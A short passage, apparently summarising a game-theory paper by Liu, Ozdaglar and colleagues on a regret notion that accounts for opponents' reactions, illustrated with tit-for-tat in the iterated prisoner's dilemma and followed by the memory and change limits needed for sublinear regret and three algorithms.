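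Their example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Two such players always cooperate and receive 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 if both always defect. Tit-for-tat has linear external regret because defecting would give a higher payoff in every round if the other player kept cooperating regardless. But the other player would retaliate, and the new regret, which accounts for this, is sublinear.

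Without restrictions, this regret is also linear in the worst case. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that sublinear regret requires limits on how much the comparison strategies change over time and on the memory of both the comparison strategies and the opponents' strategies. Players must behave similarly after similar histories. The minimisation problem is not convex, so one of their algorithms assumes access to an optimisation oracle and another minimises a linearised version of the regret. A third minimises the regret directly, but only when the opponents change their strategies slowly.
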